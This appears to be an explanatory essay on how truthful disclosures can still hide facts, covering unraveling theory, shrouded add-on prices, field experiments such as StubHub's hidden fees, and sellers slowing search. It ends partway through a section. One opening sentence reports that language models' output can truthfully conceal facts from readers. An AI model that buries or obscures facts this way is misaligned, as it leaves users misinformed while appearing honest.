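# Hiding Facts While Disclosing Them: Obfuscation, Shrouding and Information Overload

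## How a true disclosure can leave a reader uninformed

A tenant signs a fourteen-page lease. A clause on page eleven, printed in the same type as the rest, renews the lease for a full year unless the tenant gives notice ninety days before it ends. The tenant never reads that far, misses the date and owes another year's rent, even though the landlord disclosed everything truthfully.

Truthful concealment means leaving a reader ignorant of a fact that somebody has truthfully disclosed to them. Economists, accountants and lawyers have studied it in hotel bills, annual reports, mortgage securities and the documents that opposing sides exchange in lawsuits. More recently, computer scientists have found it in the output of language models, programs that write text on request. The party that discloses the information is the sender, and the party that must act on it is the receiver. In most economic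 research, the sender is a seller and the receiver is a buyer.

Truthful concealment differs from both lying and silence. In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) gives the example of a diamond that weighs one ounce. A seller who claims it weighs two ounces is lying. A seller who claims "at least half an ounce", or says nothing, has not lied but has not disclosed the weight either. Antifraud law prohibits lies, and disclosure law limits silence. In the United States, the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 requires public companies to file audited accounts every year, and the Truth in Lending Act of 1968 requires lenders to state the key terms and costs of a loan. A landlord who puts a clause on page eleven of a lease has complied with both kinds of law, at least on a literal reading. A sender who can neither lie nor stay silent about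 bad news can still choose where to put it, how to present it, and how much other information to include.

Each of those choices allows a different form of concealment. A sender can leave a fact out of view, as a bank does when it lists its fee for foreign withdrawals on a web page that customers don't pass through when they open an account. A sender can make a fact hard to work out. A gym that charges $4.90 a week, with the first four weeks free and a $39 service fee every six months, has disclosed the price of a year's membership without printing the total, which is $313.20. Or a sender can surround a fact with a large amount of other material, as the landlord did. Real documents mix the three. The gym, for example, may also put its service fee on page nine.

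### Why hiding ought to fail

Economists had a strong reason to expect these tactics to fail. Their argument, called unraveling, is about withholding information, and an example with graded goods illustrates it.

Five beekeepers each sell honey of a different grade, from 1 to 5. Buyers cannot judge the grade from the jar, but they know that the five grades are equally common, and they will pay $10 for each point of grade. Every beekeeper has an inspector's certificate that nobody can forge and can show it for free. If none of them do, buyers expect a grade of 3 and pay $30 for any jar. The beekeeper with grade 5 honey could sell it for $50 by showing the certificate, and does so. Buyers now know that honey sold without a certificate is grade 4 at best, so they pay less for it, and the beekeeper with grade 4 has a reason to show a certificate too.

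| Grades still silent | Price of a silent jar | Best silent grade | Its price with the certificate on show |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | $30 | 5 | $50 |
| 1 to 4 | $25 | 4 | $40 |
| 1 to 3 | $20 | 3 | $30 |
| 1 and 2 | $15 | 2 | $20 |
| 1 | $10 | 1 | $10 |

At the bottom of the table only the worst beekeeper is silent, and everybody knows why.

The result holds even without competition. Grossman considered a single seller whose boxes could each hold from zero to 100 apples. If a box has no label, a buyer can conclude that it is empty, because a seller with three apples would have written "at least three". If the label reads "at least six", the box holds exactly six, since a seller with seven would have claimed seven. More generally, a seller can always prove the exact quality and collect the price that an informed buyer would pay, so any vaguer statement the seller chooses must bring in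 at least as much. Suppose two sellers, one with goods worth $40 and one with goods worth $20, made the same vague statement. A buyer who could not tell them apart would pay something in between, so the better seller would earn less than $40 and would do better to prove the quality. Sellers with goods of different quality therefore never make the same statement, and buyers can infer the exact quality even from a vague one.

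Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same conclusion for a salesman on commission who may withhold any of his data but may not misreport them. The buyer treats whatever is missing as unfavourable, so the salesman's best strategy is to disclose everything. Milgrom explicitly noted that this demands a lot of the buyer, who must be able to check even the claim "I have reported everything I know".

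If the argument held generally, governments would have little need to compel disclosure. Grossman drew that conclusion for cases where disclosure costs nothing, but he asked readers to treat it with extreme caution because the theorem fails once disclosure is costly. In *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, a review of research on product ratings and certificates, Dranove and Jin (2010) found that unraveling often does not occur in practice, and they listed eight assumptions it depends on. For instance, sellers must know the quality of their goods, quality must run along a single scale, and buyers must form rational expectations about a silent seller's goods.

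That last assumption is doubtful even in very simple settings. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, ran a laboratory game in which senders could disclose or withhold private information. The senders disclosed favourable information and withheld the rest, and their beliefs about how receivers would react were accurate on average. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about what they had not been told, unless they got repeated feedback. The game is very different from a lease, but it isolates the inference on which the whole argument depends.

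### What the argument takes for granted about the reader

The beekeepers' buyers notice when a certificate is missing, understand a certificate when they see one, and can read it without effort or expense. Each form of truthful concealment works by removing one of these conditions.

Keeping a fact out of view undermines the assumption that the reader will think to ask about it. Readers take silence as bad news only if they expected to hear something. A traveller who has never considered that a bank might charge for foreign withdrawals does not wonder why the advertisement leaves out the fee, and so does not think less of the bank's offer. Grossman noted in a footnote that if only a few specific facts matter, a buyer will simply ask about them. But a house can have so many possible defects that the buyer has no idea what to ask. According to Dranove and Jin, most consumers do not know that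 rating services publish scores for hospitals, and hospitals with middling scores rarely mention them. Patients may therefore go on believing that their own hospital is above average.

Grossman's model assumes that buyers know everything that follows from a statement, so it does not cover facts that are disclosed but hard to work out. The model treats a disclosure as a set of possible qualities that must include the true one. Silence corresponds to the set of all possible qualities, and full disclosure to a set containing only the true one. The gym's price list is a full disclosure by this standard because only one annual price is consistent with it, but it might as well be silence to a customer who cannot or will not do the sum. Grossman deliberately set such cases aside, giving the example of a doctor who has made a real contribution to the study of ulcers. Explaining this contribution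 to a patient might take the equivalent of four years of medical school. The doctor could instead quickly claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, but that claim would be impossible to check.

The unraveling argument assumes that reading is free, but a long disclosure takes time to read. Suppose the inspector's certificate is so long that reading it takes $12 worth of the buyer's time, and the buyer deducts this from any offer for a jar with a certificate. The beekeeper with grade 5 still gains by showing it ($38 against $30), and so does the one with grade 4 ($28 against $25). The one with grade 3 would get $18 with the certificate and $20 without it, so the unraveling stops there and the three lowest grades sell at one price. If reading cost only $6, the beekeeper with grade 3 would show the certificate too, and only the two lowest grades would still be hidden. The beekeeper with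 the worst honey therefore benefits when certificates are tedious to read. Dranove and Jin report the same pattern in models where the seller bears the cost of disclosing: only sellers above some quality threshold disclose.

Herbert Simon described the underlying scarcity of attention in *Designing Organizations for an Information-Rich World* (1971), ten years before Grossman and Milgrom published. His neighbours had bought their daughter a pair of rabbits that turned out to be a male and a female, and he observed that a world rich in rabbits is poor in lettuce. Information likewise uses up the attention of the people who receive it, so "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". The blog post *Economics of Information Overload* (Conversable Economist, 2015) reprints passages from the essay, including one in which Simon argued that most of the cost of information falls on the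 recipient. He suggested that his friends count their hours of reading when working out what the *New York Times* cost them. Adding thirty pages to a contract takes the sender very little time or money, but the other side has to spend far more time reading them.

The time, effort or computation needed to get a fact out of a disclosure depends on the reader as well as the document. A clause that a property lawyer understands in one minute may take a tenant an afternoon.

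Simon was fairly relaxed about the danger. He pointed out that people have always had to deal with talkers who produce arguments faster than anyone can refute them, and that they have rules for it, such as one he learned from his father: "Never sign in the presence of a salesman." The rule gives people time to think. It would have helped the tenant, who could have taken the lease home and read to the end. It would help the bank's customer much less, because having another day to think does not make someone aware of a question that nobody has raised.

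Limited attention also changes what an honest but self-interested sender chooses to show. In one version of Milgrom's sales game, the buyer can take in only some of the salesman's facts, say three out of ten. In equilibrium the salesman presents the three most favourable, and the buyer assumes that the other seven are no better than the weakest of those three. A later article, *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom 2008), describes a furnace salesman with a chart on which one model has the lower lifetime cost. A sceptical customer will not overpay on average for that furnace, but will still not learn the facts the salesman left out.

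### Hiding on purpose and hiding by selection

A defender of the unraveling argument could extend it to clarity. A beekeeper with grade 5 honey would print the grade on the lid, so buyers should treat a forty-page certificate like a missing one and assume the lowest grade. Good sellers would then write plainly, and obscurity would reveal bad sellers as surely as silence does.

Some readers do reason like this, but obscurity is often not a reliable sign of something to hide. The ulcer doctor's work is hard to explain. Grossman described another innocent source of clutter in the sale of new shares, where the law requires the issuer to disclose every fact that matters to a purchaser. Buyers who lose money can sue over anything left out, so issuers protect themselves by disclosing an enormous amount, some of it irrelevant, and leave the buyer to sort through it. In his account, the disclosures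 become so noisy that they may no longer reveal the quality of the seller. Issuers with nothing to hide thus obscure the facts through caution, and they give cover to any issuer who does want to hide something, since a long prospectus no longer looks suspicious.

A message can be hard to read for more than one reason. In intended concealment, the sender knows that a fact would lose a sale and chooses its place or wording for that reason. In selected concealment, messages that happen to be hard to read survive because something rewards them.

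Suppose an insurer tests two wordings of its renewal letter each spring, sending each to 1,000 customers and keeping whichever brings in more renewals. One gives the price increase in its opening line, and 780 customers renew. The other gives the same increase, correctly, in the middle of a paragraph about improved cover, and 850 renew. The staff compare the two totals, keep the second letter, and test two variations on it the next spring. After several rounds the insurer may have a letter as obscure as one written to deceive, although nobody set out to hide the price and some of the staff may sincerely think that customers like the improved cover.

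The process needs messages that vary, a reward that depends on how receivers respond, and receivers who never find out what they missed or find out too late to change their response. If many customers noticed the increase on their next bank statement and cancelled, and the insurer counted those cancellations, the plain letter might do better. Feedback matters here for the same reason as in the experiment by Jin and colleagues, where receivers were too trusting when they did not get repeated feedback.

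The text of a letter does not show whether deliberate hiding or selection produced it. An investigator who suspects intent can look for a memo proposing to move the price to the second page. Selection leaves no such memo, so the way to detect it is to ask customers who have read the letter what they will be paying. The remedies also differ. A ban on deliberate hiding would change nothing at this insurer, because nobody there is hiding anything on purpose. The letters would probably change if the insurer counted the customers who can state their new price instead of the customers who renew.

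## Hotel extras and printer ink: prices left out of view

Inkjet printers are cheap, but their ink is expensive. Gabaix and Laibson (2006), in *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets*, put the lifetime cost of the patented cartridges at about ten times the price of the printer. They cite a study in which only 3 percent of owners said they had known the cost of printing when they bought the machine. On Hewlett-Packard's website, the cost of printing was more clicks away from a printer's home page than any other information about that printer. Gabaix and Laibson call such a feature shrouded, because the seller hides it even though showing it would cost almost nothing.

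Gabaix and Laibson agree that shrouding would backfire if every buyer reasoned like the beekeepers' customers, because buyers would assume that a hidden price is high. Their model also includes buyers who don't think about ink at all when they choose a printer, and they use it to examine whether competition would protect those buyers.

### Base goods, add-ons and two kinds of buyer

Each seller offers a base good, such as a hotel room, and an add-on that the buyer pays for later, such as parking or telephone calls. Myopic buyers ignore the add-on when they choose a seller unless somebody shows them its price. Sophisticated buyers always take it into account. If they can't see the price, they work out what a seller who hides it would charge.

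Anyone who expects an expensive add-on can prepare for it, for instance by bringing a mobile phone to avoid using the hotel's. Preparing takes effort or causes inconvenience worth *e* dollars. The seller can charge at most *p̄* for the add-on. This cap may come from regulation, or from the price at which a customer would complain, leave or find a last-minute way out. It is higher than *e*, so avoiding the add-on in advance is better than paying the maximum price.

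The game then runs in three steps:

1. Sellers set both prices and decide whether to advertise the price of the add-on. Advertising is free.
2. Buyers choose a seller and decide whether to prepare. If any seller has advertised add-on prices, some of the myopic buyers notice, and they then act like sophisticated buyers towards every seller.
3. Buyers see the add-on price, and those who haven't prepared pay it.

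The paper's main example is a hotel room that costs Hilton $100 to supply. The guests, who are all myopic, also spend $20 on extras, which for simplicity cost the hotel nothing. Competition drives Hilton's revenue down to its costs, so it advertises rooms at $80 and collects the other $20 from extras.

A rival chain called Transparent charges $100 for a room, includes the extras, and runs an advertisement warning travellers about Hilton's charges. If every traveller reads and believes the advertisement, they can all avoid Hilton's extras with $10 worth of inconvenience, perhaps by taking taxis instead of renting a car that needs parking. A stay at Hilton then costs them $80 plus $10, and a stay at Transparent costs $100, so they all book with Hilton. Transparent has only taught Hilton's customers how to get a better deal from Hilton. To win them over, it would have to charge less than $90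 for a room that costs it $100 to provide.

### How many myopic buyers it takes

The example assumes that every guest starts out myopic. In the lecture slides *Shrouded Attributes*, Sarver (2024) works through it with a mix of myopic and informed guests. If a share α of guests is myopic, a hotel that hides a $20 charge collects an average of 20α dollars per guest from it, so competition sets the room price at 100 − 20α. An informed guest pays that price and bears inconvenience worth $10, and a rival with open prices has to match the total. The table shows the results for four mixes.

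| Myopic guests | Room price with extras hidden | Total a myopic guest pays | Cost to a guest who avoids the extras | Most a rival can earn per guest by revealing prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $80 | $100 | $90 | –$10 |
| 75% | $85 | $105 | $95 | –$5 |
| 50% | $90 | $110 | $100 | $0 |
| 25% | $95 | $115 | $105 | just under $5 |

When only a quarter of guests are myopic, Transparent can advertise a $95 room with $9 extras, undercut Hilton for informed guests, and make $4 on each guest. Firms then stop hiding prices, and competition brings the room to $90 and the extras to $10, at which point nobody bothers to avoid the extras.

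The general condition follows from comparing what the add-on earns under each policy. A seller who hides the price charges the cap, and only myopic buyers pay it, which brings in αp̄ per customer. A seller who reveals the price can charge informed buyers at most *e*, since they would avoid anything dearer, but then everyone buys and the add-on brings in *e* per customer. Informed buyers bear a cost of *e* in both cases, by paying or by avoiding, so they choose between sellers on the base price alone. At any given base price the two policies attract the same number of customers, and hiding is more profitable when αp̄ > e, or

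α > e/p̄.

For the hotel, the threshold is 10/20, or 50 percent. Above it, sellers hide the add-on, charge p̄ for it, and set the base price at c − αp̄ + μ, where *c* is the cost of the base good and μ is the profit per customer that competition allows (zero under perfect competition). Below it, they show the add-on, charge *e* for it, and set the base price at c − e + μ. If the add-on costs ĉ to supply, the threshold becomes (e − ĉ)/(p̄ − ĉ).

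In this model, sellers earn the same profit per customer, μ, whether they hide prices or show them, so shrouding doesn't require collusion.

Some markets can settle on either hidden or revealed prices, because a seller who reveals prices also educates its competitors' buyers. If 75 percent of guests are myopic and half of them notice an advertisement, one hotel's campaign leaves 37.5 percent myopic, which is below the threshold. No hotel gains by being the first to reveal its prices, but once some have done so, the others have no reason to go back to hiding theirs. If only a fifth of myopic guests notice, 60 percent remain myopic, and even a tiny advertising cost leaves hidden prices as the only stable outcome.

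### The curse of debiasing

With three myopic guests for every sophisticated one, Hilton earns $5 on each myopic guest, who pays $105 in all, and loses $15 on each sophisticated guest, who pays $85. The myopic guests pay for the sophisticated guests' discount. Hilton would like to turn the sophisticated guests away, but it can't identify them when they book.

Hilton makes $5 on a myopic guest but loses $15 on the same guest once he learns about the extras, and he still doesn't switch to Transparent. Neither hotel therefore has a reason to inform him. Gabaix and Laibson call this the curse of debiasing, and they see it in other markets too. A bank customer who understands the charges keeps the $50 gift for opening an account and avoids some of the fees. An informed printer buyer chooses the cheap machine, then prints in draft mode and in black and white to save ink.

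The economist Carl Shapiro argued in 1995 that competition would solve the problem of hidden add-on prices, because a manufacturer could win customers by advertising a low total cost of ownership. Whether he is right depends on how much it costs informed buyers to avoid the add-on. If avoiding the hotel's extras cost $18 instead of $10, hotels would hide the prices only when more than 90 percent of guests were myopic, and Shapiro would be right in most markets.

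Hidden prices also waste effort. Sophisticated guests spend $10 worth of effort avoiding extras that cost the hotel nothing to provide. When a quarter of guests are sophisticated, this waste averages $2.50 per guest. A campaign that raised the sophisticated share to 40 percent would increase the average to $4. It would also raise the room price to $88, so the remaining myopic guests would pay $108 in total. The waste disappears only if the campaign pushes the myopic share below half.

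### Shipping charges, sales tax and ticket fees

The model assumes that many buyers ignore prices they aren't shown and predicts that sellers gain nothing by showing them. Most of the field evidence concerns the assumption about buyers.

Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan ran an early test on eBay, summarised in Marginal Revolution's *Make Money on eBay* (2006). They held 80 auctions of new CDs and Xbox games, varying the opening bid and the shipping charge on identical items. A bidder who adds the two together should care only about the total. According to a Newswise press release, auctions with a low opening bid and high shipping attracted more bidders, attracted them earlier, and brought in more revenue. This doesn't prove that bidders overlooked the shipping charge, since a low opening bid might attract people regardless of what they think about shipping.

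Later work separated the two explanations by varying whether bidders could see the charge. Hossain and Morgan's working paper, *Shrouded Attributes and Information Suppression*, reported that the way they split the price affected revenue only when part of it was hidden. The published study under the same title, by Brown, Hossain and Morgan (2010), found that raising hidden shipping charges increased sellers' revenue, and that changes in the number of bidders didn't explain the result. Sellers with low shipping charges, however, did better when they disclosed them. The working paper also studied a change eBay made. Once the site displayed shipping fees prominently, sellers no longer gained by putting more of the price into shipping, and their average revenue seems to have gone up. One explanation is that some bidders had been assuming the worst about charges they couldn't see, as sophisticated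 buyers do in the model.

Most stores in the United States leave sales tax off the shelf price and add it at the register, so the tax can be used to test the effect of a hidden charge in an ordinary shop. For *Salience and Taxation*, Chetty, Looney and Kroft (2009) persuaded a supermarket in Northern California to display it. In early 2006 they gave about 750 cosmetics, hair accessories and deodorants an extra tag showing the price with the 7.375 percent tax included. The store's managers expected to lose sales, so they limited the trial to three weeks and to products that weren't sales leaders.

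As the managers had expected, weekly sales in the tagged categories fell, by 1.30 units per category, while sales of other toiletries in the same store rose by 0.84, a relative fall of 2.14 units. In two similar stores without the tags, the same comparison showed a relative rise of only 0.06 units. Combining the comparisons gives a drop of 2.20 units from a base of about 29, or 7.6 percent. When Chetty and colleagues repeated the analysis on thousands of made-up trials in other weeks, stores and product groups, about 7 percent produced a fall as large as the real one, so the evidence is good but not overwhelming.

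A 1 percent price rise normally cut sales of these products by 1.59 percent, so shoppers who had been ignoring the tax completely should have cut their purchases by about 11.7 percent when they saw it. Purchases actually fell by about two-thirds of that amount. Shoppers therefore seem to have responded to the unposted tax as if it were about a third of its real size.

The tags could have put people off simply because they were new and numerous. To check, Chetty and colleagues compared two taxes on beer across American states from 1970 to 2003. The posted price includes the excise tax but not the sales tax. An excise increase that raised the price by 1 percent reduced beer consumption by about 0.87 percent, while an equivalent sales tax increase reduced it by 0.20 percent at most. The gap remained after three years.

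When the researchers asked grocery shoppers which of eight products were taxed, the median shopper got seven right. Most people knew about the tax but didn't count it when choosing what to buy. Myopia in the model covers both this neglect and ignorance of the charge, but the distinction matters for remedies, since telling people about a charge may not help much if they already know about it.

StubHub, an online marketplace for resold event tickets, had shown prices with all fees included since January 2014, like the Transparent hotel chain. In August 2015 it ran an experiment on several million visitors, which Blake, Moshary and colleagues (2020) analysed in *Price Salience and Product Choice*. For half of its American visitors, StubHub left out its fee of about 15 percent until the checkout page. Those visitors spent about 21 percent more than the others during the experiment. They were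 14.1 percent more likely to buy at least once, and the buyers among them chose seats that cost 5.7 percent more on average. The move to better seats accounted for at least 28 percent of the extra revenue.

In the page-by-page records, 28 percent of visitors who hadn't seen the fee clicked through to a particular ticket, compared with 24 percent of those who had. At the checkout, 19 percent of visitors who first saw the fee there completed the purchase, compared with 33 percent of those who had known the full price all along. Many people backed out when they saw the total, but not enough to cancel the gain from drawing more people in.

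In a study of a German cinema chain that hid a surcharge for 3D films until checkout, the two effects did cancel, and sales were the same either way. The researchers argued that hiding a charge matters less online, where shoppers often have a single product in mind and can back out with a click. Blake and colleagues disagree, because StubHub's visitors could also back out easily and the late fee still had a large effect. An earlier StubHub experiment supports their result, although less precisely. In 2012 the site showed fees from the start for 33 of 99 professional soccer matches, and visitors were about 12 percent less likely to buy tickets for those matches. That difference narrowly misses the usual standard of statistical significance.

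After the 2015 experiment, StubHub began showing fees late in the purchase across its whole site, as Ticketmaster and other sites already did. Laws requiring all-in prices now forbid this practice in some places. Like the insurer with its renewal letters, StubHub tried two truthful presentations and kept the one that brought in more money. The change is also good evidence for the model's prediction that openness can be unprofitable, since StubHub was already open about its prices and found it more profitable to stop.

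The experiments don't directly test the curse of debiasing, because StubHub's fee, shipping charges and sales tax are all unavoidable, so buyers couldn't pay only the low base price. Gabaix and Laibson suggest testing it more closely by estimating αp̄/e for a range of markets and seeing whether sellers hide more where the ratio is higher.

### Charges that buyers cannot avoid

In the hotel model, competition returns the money from the extras to guests as cheaper rooms. Heidhues, Kőszegi and Murooka (2017), in *Inferior Products and Profitable Deception*, study unavoidable charges when a seller can't cut the advertised price far enough to return all the money. American law prevents mutual funds from giving new investors a discount at existing investors' expense, so the entry fee cannot fall below zero. Credit card companies face a similar limit, since paying people to take a card would attract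 customers who take the money and use another card.

Suppose an account costs a bank $100 to run and is worth $112 to a customer. The bank cannot advertise a price below $90, but it can add hidden charges of up to $40. Customers think they are paying $90 but end up paying $130, so the bank makes $30 on each one. If two banks share the market equally, each makes $15 per potential customer. A bank that revealed the charges could take the whole market, but informed customers would pay at most $112, so it would earn only $12 per customer, and both banks therefore keep quiet. With three banks, each one's share falls to $10, so one of them reveals the charges, and competition pushes the price down to cost.

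If the account is worth only $95 to customers, no informed customer would pay enough to cover its cost, so a bank that revealed the charges would earn nothing. Banks therefore keep hiding the charges no matter how many competitors enter the market, and the most dependable profits come from products that customers would be better off without.

A better alternative can help keep a product's true cost hidden. If customers who learn that cost switch to the alternative, and competition has already removed the profit on it, no seller gains by telling them. Heidhues and colleagues use this to explain why expensive, actively managed mutual funds survive alongside cheap funds that track an index. Informed investors buy the index funds instead, so they put no pressure on the expensive funds' fees.

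The paper also argues in reverse that if an industry has many competitors and still hides its charges profitably, its product is probably bad. This inference needs caution because it assumes that a single seller can inform every customer for free, which the paper itself calls unrealistically extreme. Where informing people is expensive, sellers of good products may also hide their charges.

The two models imply different effects for price caps. In the hotel example with 75 percent myopic guests, a rule that cut the maximum charge for extras from $20 to $15 would raise the room price by $3.75, so myopic guests would save only $1.25. Where the advertised price is already at its floor, sellers have no earlier discount to take back, and customers keep the whole reduction. Heidhues and colleagues cite studies finding that regulated fees fell after a 2009 American law restricted credit card fees,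 and that other charges did not rise to replace them. Singapore has capped hotels' markup on guests' international calls at 30 Singaporean cents. Gabaix and Laibson mention this rule but doubt that regulators should routinely set markups.

### Learning, reputation and buyers who should have stayed away

In the basic hotel model, each guest faces the extras once. In an extension, buyers face the same charge repeatedly and learn from it. For example, a bank fee with the hotel's figures, capped at $20 and costing $10 to avoid, might come up ten times over the life of an account. If myopic customers pay it eight times before they learn to avoid it, the share of myopic customers needed to guarantee hidden prices rises from 50 to 62.5 percent. If they learn after four payments, no share is large enough.

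People do learn to some extent. Gabaix and Laibson cite evidence that bank customers pay fewer of these fees the longer they hold an account. At StubHub, showing the fee late raised spending by 15 percent among people who had visited the site at least ten times, compared with about 21 percent among new visitors, although frequent visitors may differ from new ones in other ways. But new customers keep arriving, old ones forget, and companies invent new fees. Gabaix and Laibson expect a fee to start out hidden and expensive, then become cheaper as buyers learn about it.

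The basic model also assumes that everyone needs a printer or a hotel room and is only choosing where to get it. In practice, some people would not buy at all if they knew the full cost. Printing ten pages a day at ten cents a page costs $1,460 over four years, which is a lot for somebody attracted by a $50 machine. A seller who publicised ink costs would lose some of these buyers, which is another reason not to mention them. The model also leaves out buyers who are fully rational but find it too slow or tiring to look up a price.

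The model also leaves out reputation, because sellers set their prices once and never meet their customers again. Gabaix and Laibson note that Ian Ayres and Barry Nalebuff blame some high add-on prices on short-sighted companies, which would earn more by pricing honestly and building a good reputation. The StubHub data give this idea little support, at least over a year. Buyers who first saw the fee at checkout were 3.3 percent less likely to abandon the site during the next twelve months than buyers who saw it from the start. Blake and colleagues warn against reading too much into that figure, because a purchase also teaches people whether the site is fast and reliable. The comparison covers only people who bought a ticket, so it leaves out the people with the most reason to think badly of StubHub, those who saw the fee at checkout and gave up.

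## Memory modules on a price-comparison site: sellers who make search slower

Unlike a hotel guest who overlooks the parking charge, people who bought computer memory through Pricewatch around 2000 thought about little except price. Pricewatch, an American price-comparison site, listed sellers of the same kind of memory module with the cheapest first, so a shopper could compare a dozen in a minute. *Search, Obfuscation, and Price Elasticities on the Internet* (2009), by Glenn Ellison and Sara Fisher Ellison, uses one retailer's sales and cost records from 2000 and 2001 to study how sellers made money under those conditions.

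Customers were very sensitive to the price of the lowest-grade modules. The Ellisons estimated an elasticity of −20 or beyond, which means that a 1 percent price increase reduced the retailer's sales of these modules by roughly a fifth. The retailer sold them at close to what it paid for them and made its money on better grades, where customers were much less price-sensitive and percentage markups were in double digits.

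Sellers moved customers from the basic module to better ones after they clicked on a cheap listing. The sellers' pages explained the basic module's drawbacks, recommended better modules and offered extras. Less attractive terms, such as a return fee, appeared only on the seller's own site. Some sellers had also listed very low prices and made up the difference on shipping, until Pricewatch limited shipping charges. Shoppers could learn the full terms by clicking through every site on the list, but that took far longer than reading the list.

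The cheap module worked as bait. When the retailer lowered its price, sales of the better modules on the same site also rose. Unlike Hilton with its rooms, a seller here may stop cutting the bait price before it has given away all the profit on upgrades, because the extra customers are mostly bargain hunters, who upgrade less often. In an invented example, a site loses $1 on each basic module and makes $15 on each better one. Of its 100 customers, 70 buy the basic module and 30 upgrade, so it earns $380. Cutting the basic price by another $2 brings in 60 more customers. If they upgraded as often as the first 100, the site would earn $384. If only five of them upgrade, it earns $150. The Ellisons found signs of this effect in the retailer's data, which helps to explain how upgrades stayed profitable on a site built for comparing prices.

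### Why one seller would slow its own customers down

All sellers gain if shopping around is tedious, but sellers who could agree to make it tedious could instead agree on a high price. Ellison and Wolitzky (2012), in *A search cost model of obfuscation*, looked for a reason why each seller would make search slower when acting alone, even if every buyer is rational and knows how sellers behave.

In their model, several sellers offer the same good. Some buyers see all the prices without having to search. The others must visit a seller to learn its price, and the seller secretly chooses how long that takes. An online seller might add screens before the final total. A shop might tell its staff to talk for longer before naming a price, and a bank might write a fee schedule that takes an hour to work through.

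The first mechanism relies on each additional hour of shopping costing a buyer more than the last. Suppose two sellers offer a module that costs them nothing to supply and that every buyer values at $100. A third of the buyers see both prices. For the rest, the first hour of shopping costs $25 and the second $35 (in general, *t* hours cost 20*t* + 5*t*² dollars). If every visit takes 12 minutes and sellers can't change that, the first visit costs a buyer $4.20 and a second would cost another $4.60.

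The sellers then vary their prices unpredictably between $7.50 and $15, with an average of about $10.40, because any fixed price would be easy to undercut. They don't charge more than $15 because at that price the buyer can expect to save $4.60 by trying the other seller, which is what the second visit costs.

Suppose the seller charging $15 now keeps its visitors for an extra 12 minutes. They have already spent 24 minutes shopping, so another 12-minute visit would cost them $5.00. The seller can therefore charge $15.40 and still keep them. Whenever the top price is below $100, the seller charging it can likewise raise its price slightly by making visits slightly longer. The market therefore can't settle until the top price reaches $100, the most that buyers will pay.

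Prices in the example range from $50 to $100 and average about $69. If both sellers take equally long, a visit must last between about 55 and 71 minutes. If visits were shorter, a buyer quoted $100 would go on to the other seller, and if they were longer, the slow shoppers would stay at home. A buyer who has to search gained about $85 by buying when visits took 12 minutes, but gains less than $6 when they take an hour.

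The second mechanism works even if each extra hour of search is no more burdensome than the last, as long as buyers don't know how long a visit should take. A homeowner who has never hired a builder spends three hours with the first contractor before getting a price, and concludes that quotes for this kind of job are slow. The contractor may have stretched the meeting, and a rational homeowner allows for the usual amount of stretching, but she can't tell unusual stretching from a job that is naturally slow to price. If the contractor had been quicker than usual, she would have expected a quick second quote and might have gone to get one. Ellison and Wolitzky call this signal jamming. It typically produces more delay than sellers need to keep their customers, and the excess pushes prices down somewhat, so both buyers and sellers would be better off with less delay.

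Rational buyers don't punish a slow seller by going elsewhere, because they can't see how slow it is until they visit. By then they have already spent the time, and the delay has made a second visit less attractive. A seller that speeds up gets no more visitors, because nobody knows about it in advance, and it loses some of those it has. Buyers expect delays and are right about them on average, but this gives no single seller a reason to be quick. A quick seller also has nothing to show buyers in advance that compares to the certificate of the beekeeper with the best honey.

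A seller can gain only so much from hiding delays, because people can leave halfway through a visit. Ellison and Wolitzky point out that Bank of America wouldn't gain by cutting its telephone staff to one person, because callers would hang up. They also describe a model by Wilson (2010) in which obfuscation still benefits sellers when buyers can see the delay beforehand. With two sellers, one makes itself slow and gives up some of the buyers who have to search. Its rival then concentrates on those buyers and raises its price, which can benefit both sellers.

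### Why cheaper search may change little

A comparison site, or more recently an AI shopping assistant, reduces the time it takes to reach a seller. Suppose that the unavoidable part of a visit in the example falls from 12 minutes to two. Sellers can add ten minutes of their own, and prices stay between $50 and $100. Ellison and Wolitzky prove that this full offset holds generally in their simplest model, as long as searching takes little enough time for buyers to shop at all. They don't expect the offset to be complete in real markets, and they read the Pricewatch evidence as consistent with a partial one.

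The full offset depends on delay being free to sellers. Often it is, as when a bank doesn't post a complete list of its fees. Mattress stores go to more trouble by getting manufacturers to put a different name on the same mattress for each store. When obfuscation costs something, the top price falls below the monopoly level and the sellers with the lowest prices don't obfuscate at all. The seller with the highest price obfuscates most, but between these extremes obfuscation may not rise steadily with price. In one worked case with four sellers, those charging fairly high prices don't obfuscate and let their visitors look elsewhere. A regulator therefore can't rank sellers by obfuscation just by ranking their prices.

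### Complexity as rivals multiply

*Strategic price complexity in retail financial markets* (Carlin, 2009) models a market in which each seller chooses a price and how complicated to make it. The combined complexity of the offers determines how many buyers give up on understanding the market. Buyers who understand it go to the cheapest seller, and the rest pick a seller at random.

A seller gains from confusion whenever it is more likely to win a random buyer than an informed one, who chooses the lowest price. With two sellers, each gets half of the random buyers, so a seller prefers confusion if its price is in the more expensive half of the prices that sellers charge. With ten sellers, each gets a tenth of the random buyers. A seller has at least a one-in-ten chance of being cheapest only if its price is among the lowest 23 percent, since (1 − 0.23)⁹ is about 0.1. At the other 77 percent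 of prices, it does better by adding complexity. With five sellers, adding complexity is better at 67 percent of prices.

More competition can thus mean more complexity, and Carlin shows that prices may even rise as firms enter. In Ellison and Wolitzky's model, prices can also rise when there are many sellers, but sellers obfuscate less, because a buyer who expects high prices everywhere has less to gain from a second visit. A monopolist in their model has no reason to obfuscate, because its customers cannot buy elsewhere.

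*Price Complexity in Laboratory Markets* (Beckett, 2024), a study for the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, tested the effect of complexity. Groups of two sellers and two buyers, all students at Gettysburg College, traded identical objects that cost 100 tokens to make and were worth 800 to a buyer. In some markets each seller quoted one price. In others, sellers could split the price into eight or 16 parts, which buyers had to add up themselves.

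| Parts in each price | Buyers who chose the dearer seller | Average price asked (tokens) | Average price paid (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2% | 181 | 159 |
| 8 | 12.3% | 266 | 236 |
| 16 | 17.8% | 293 | 272 |

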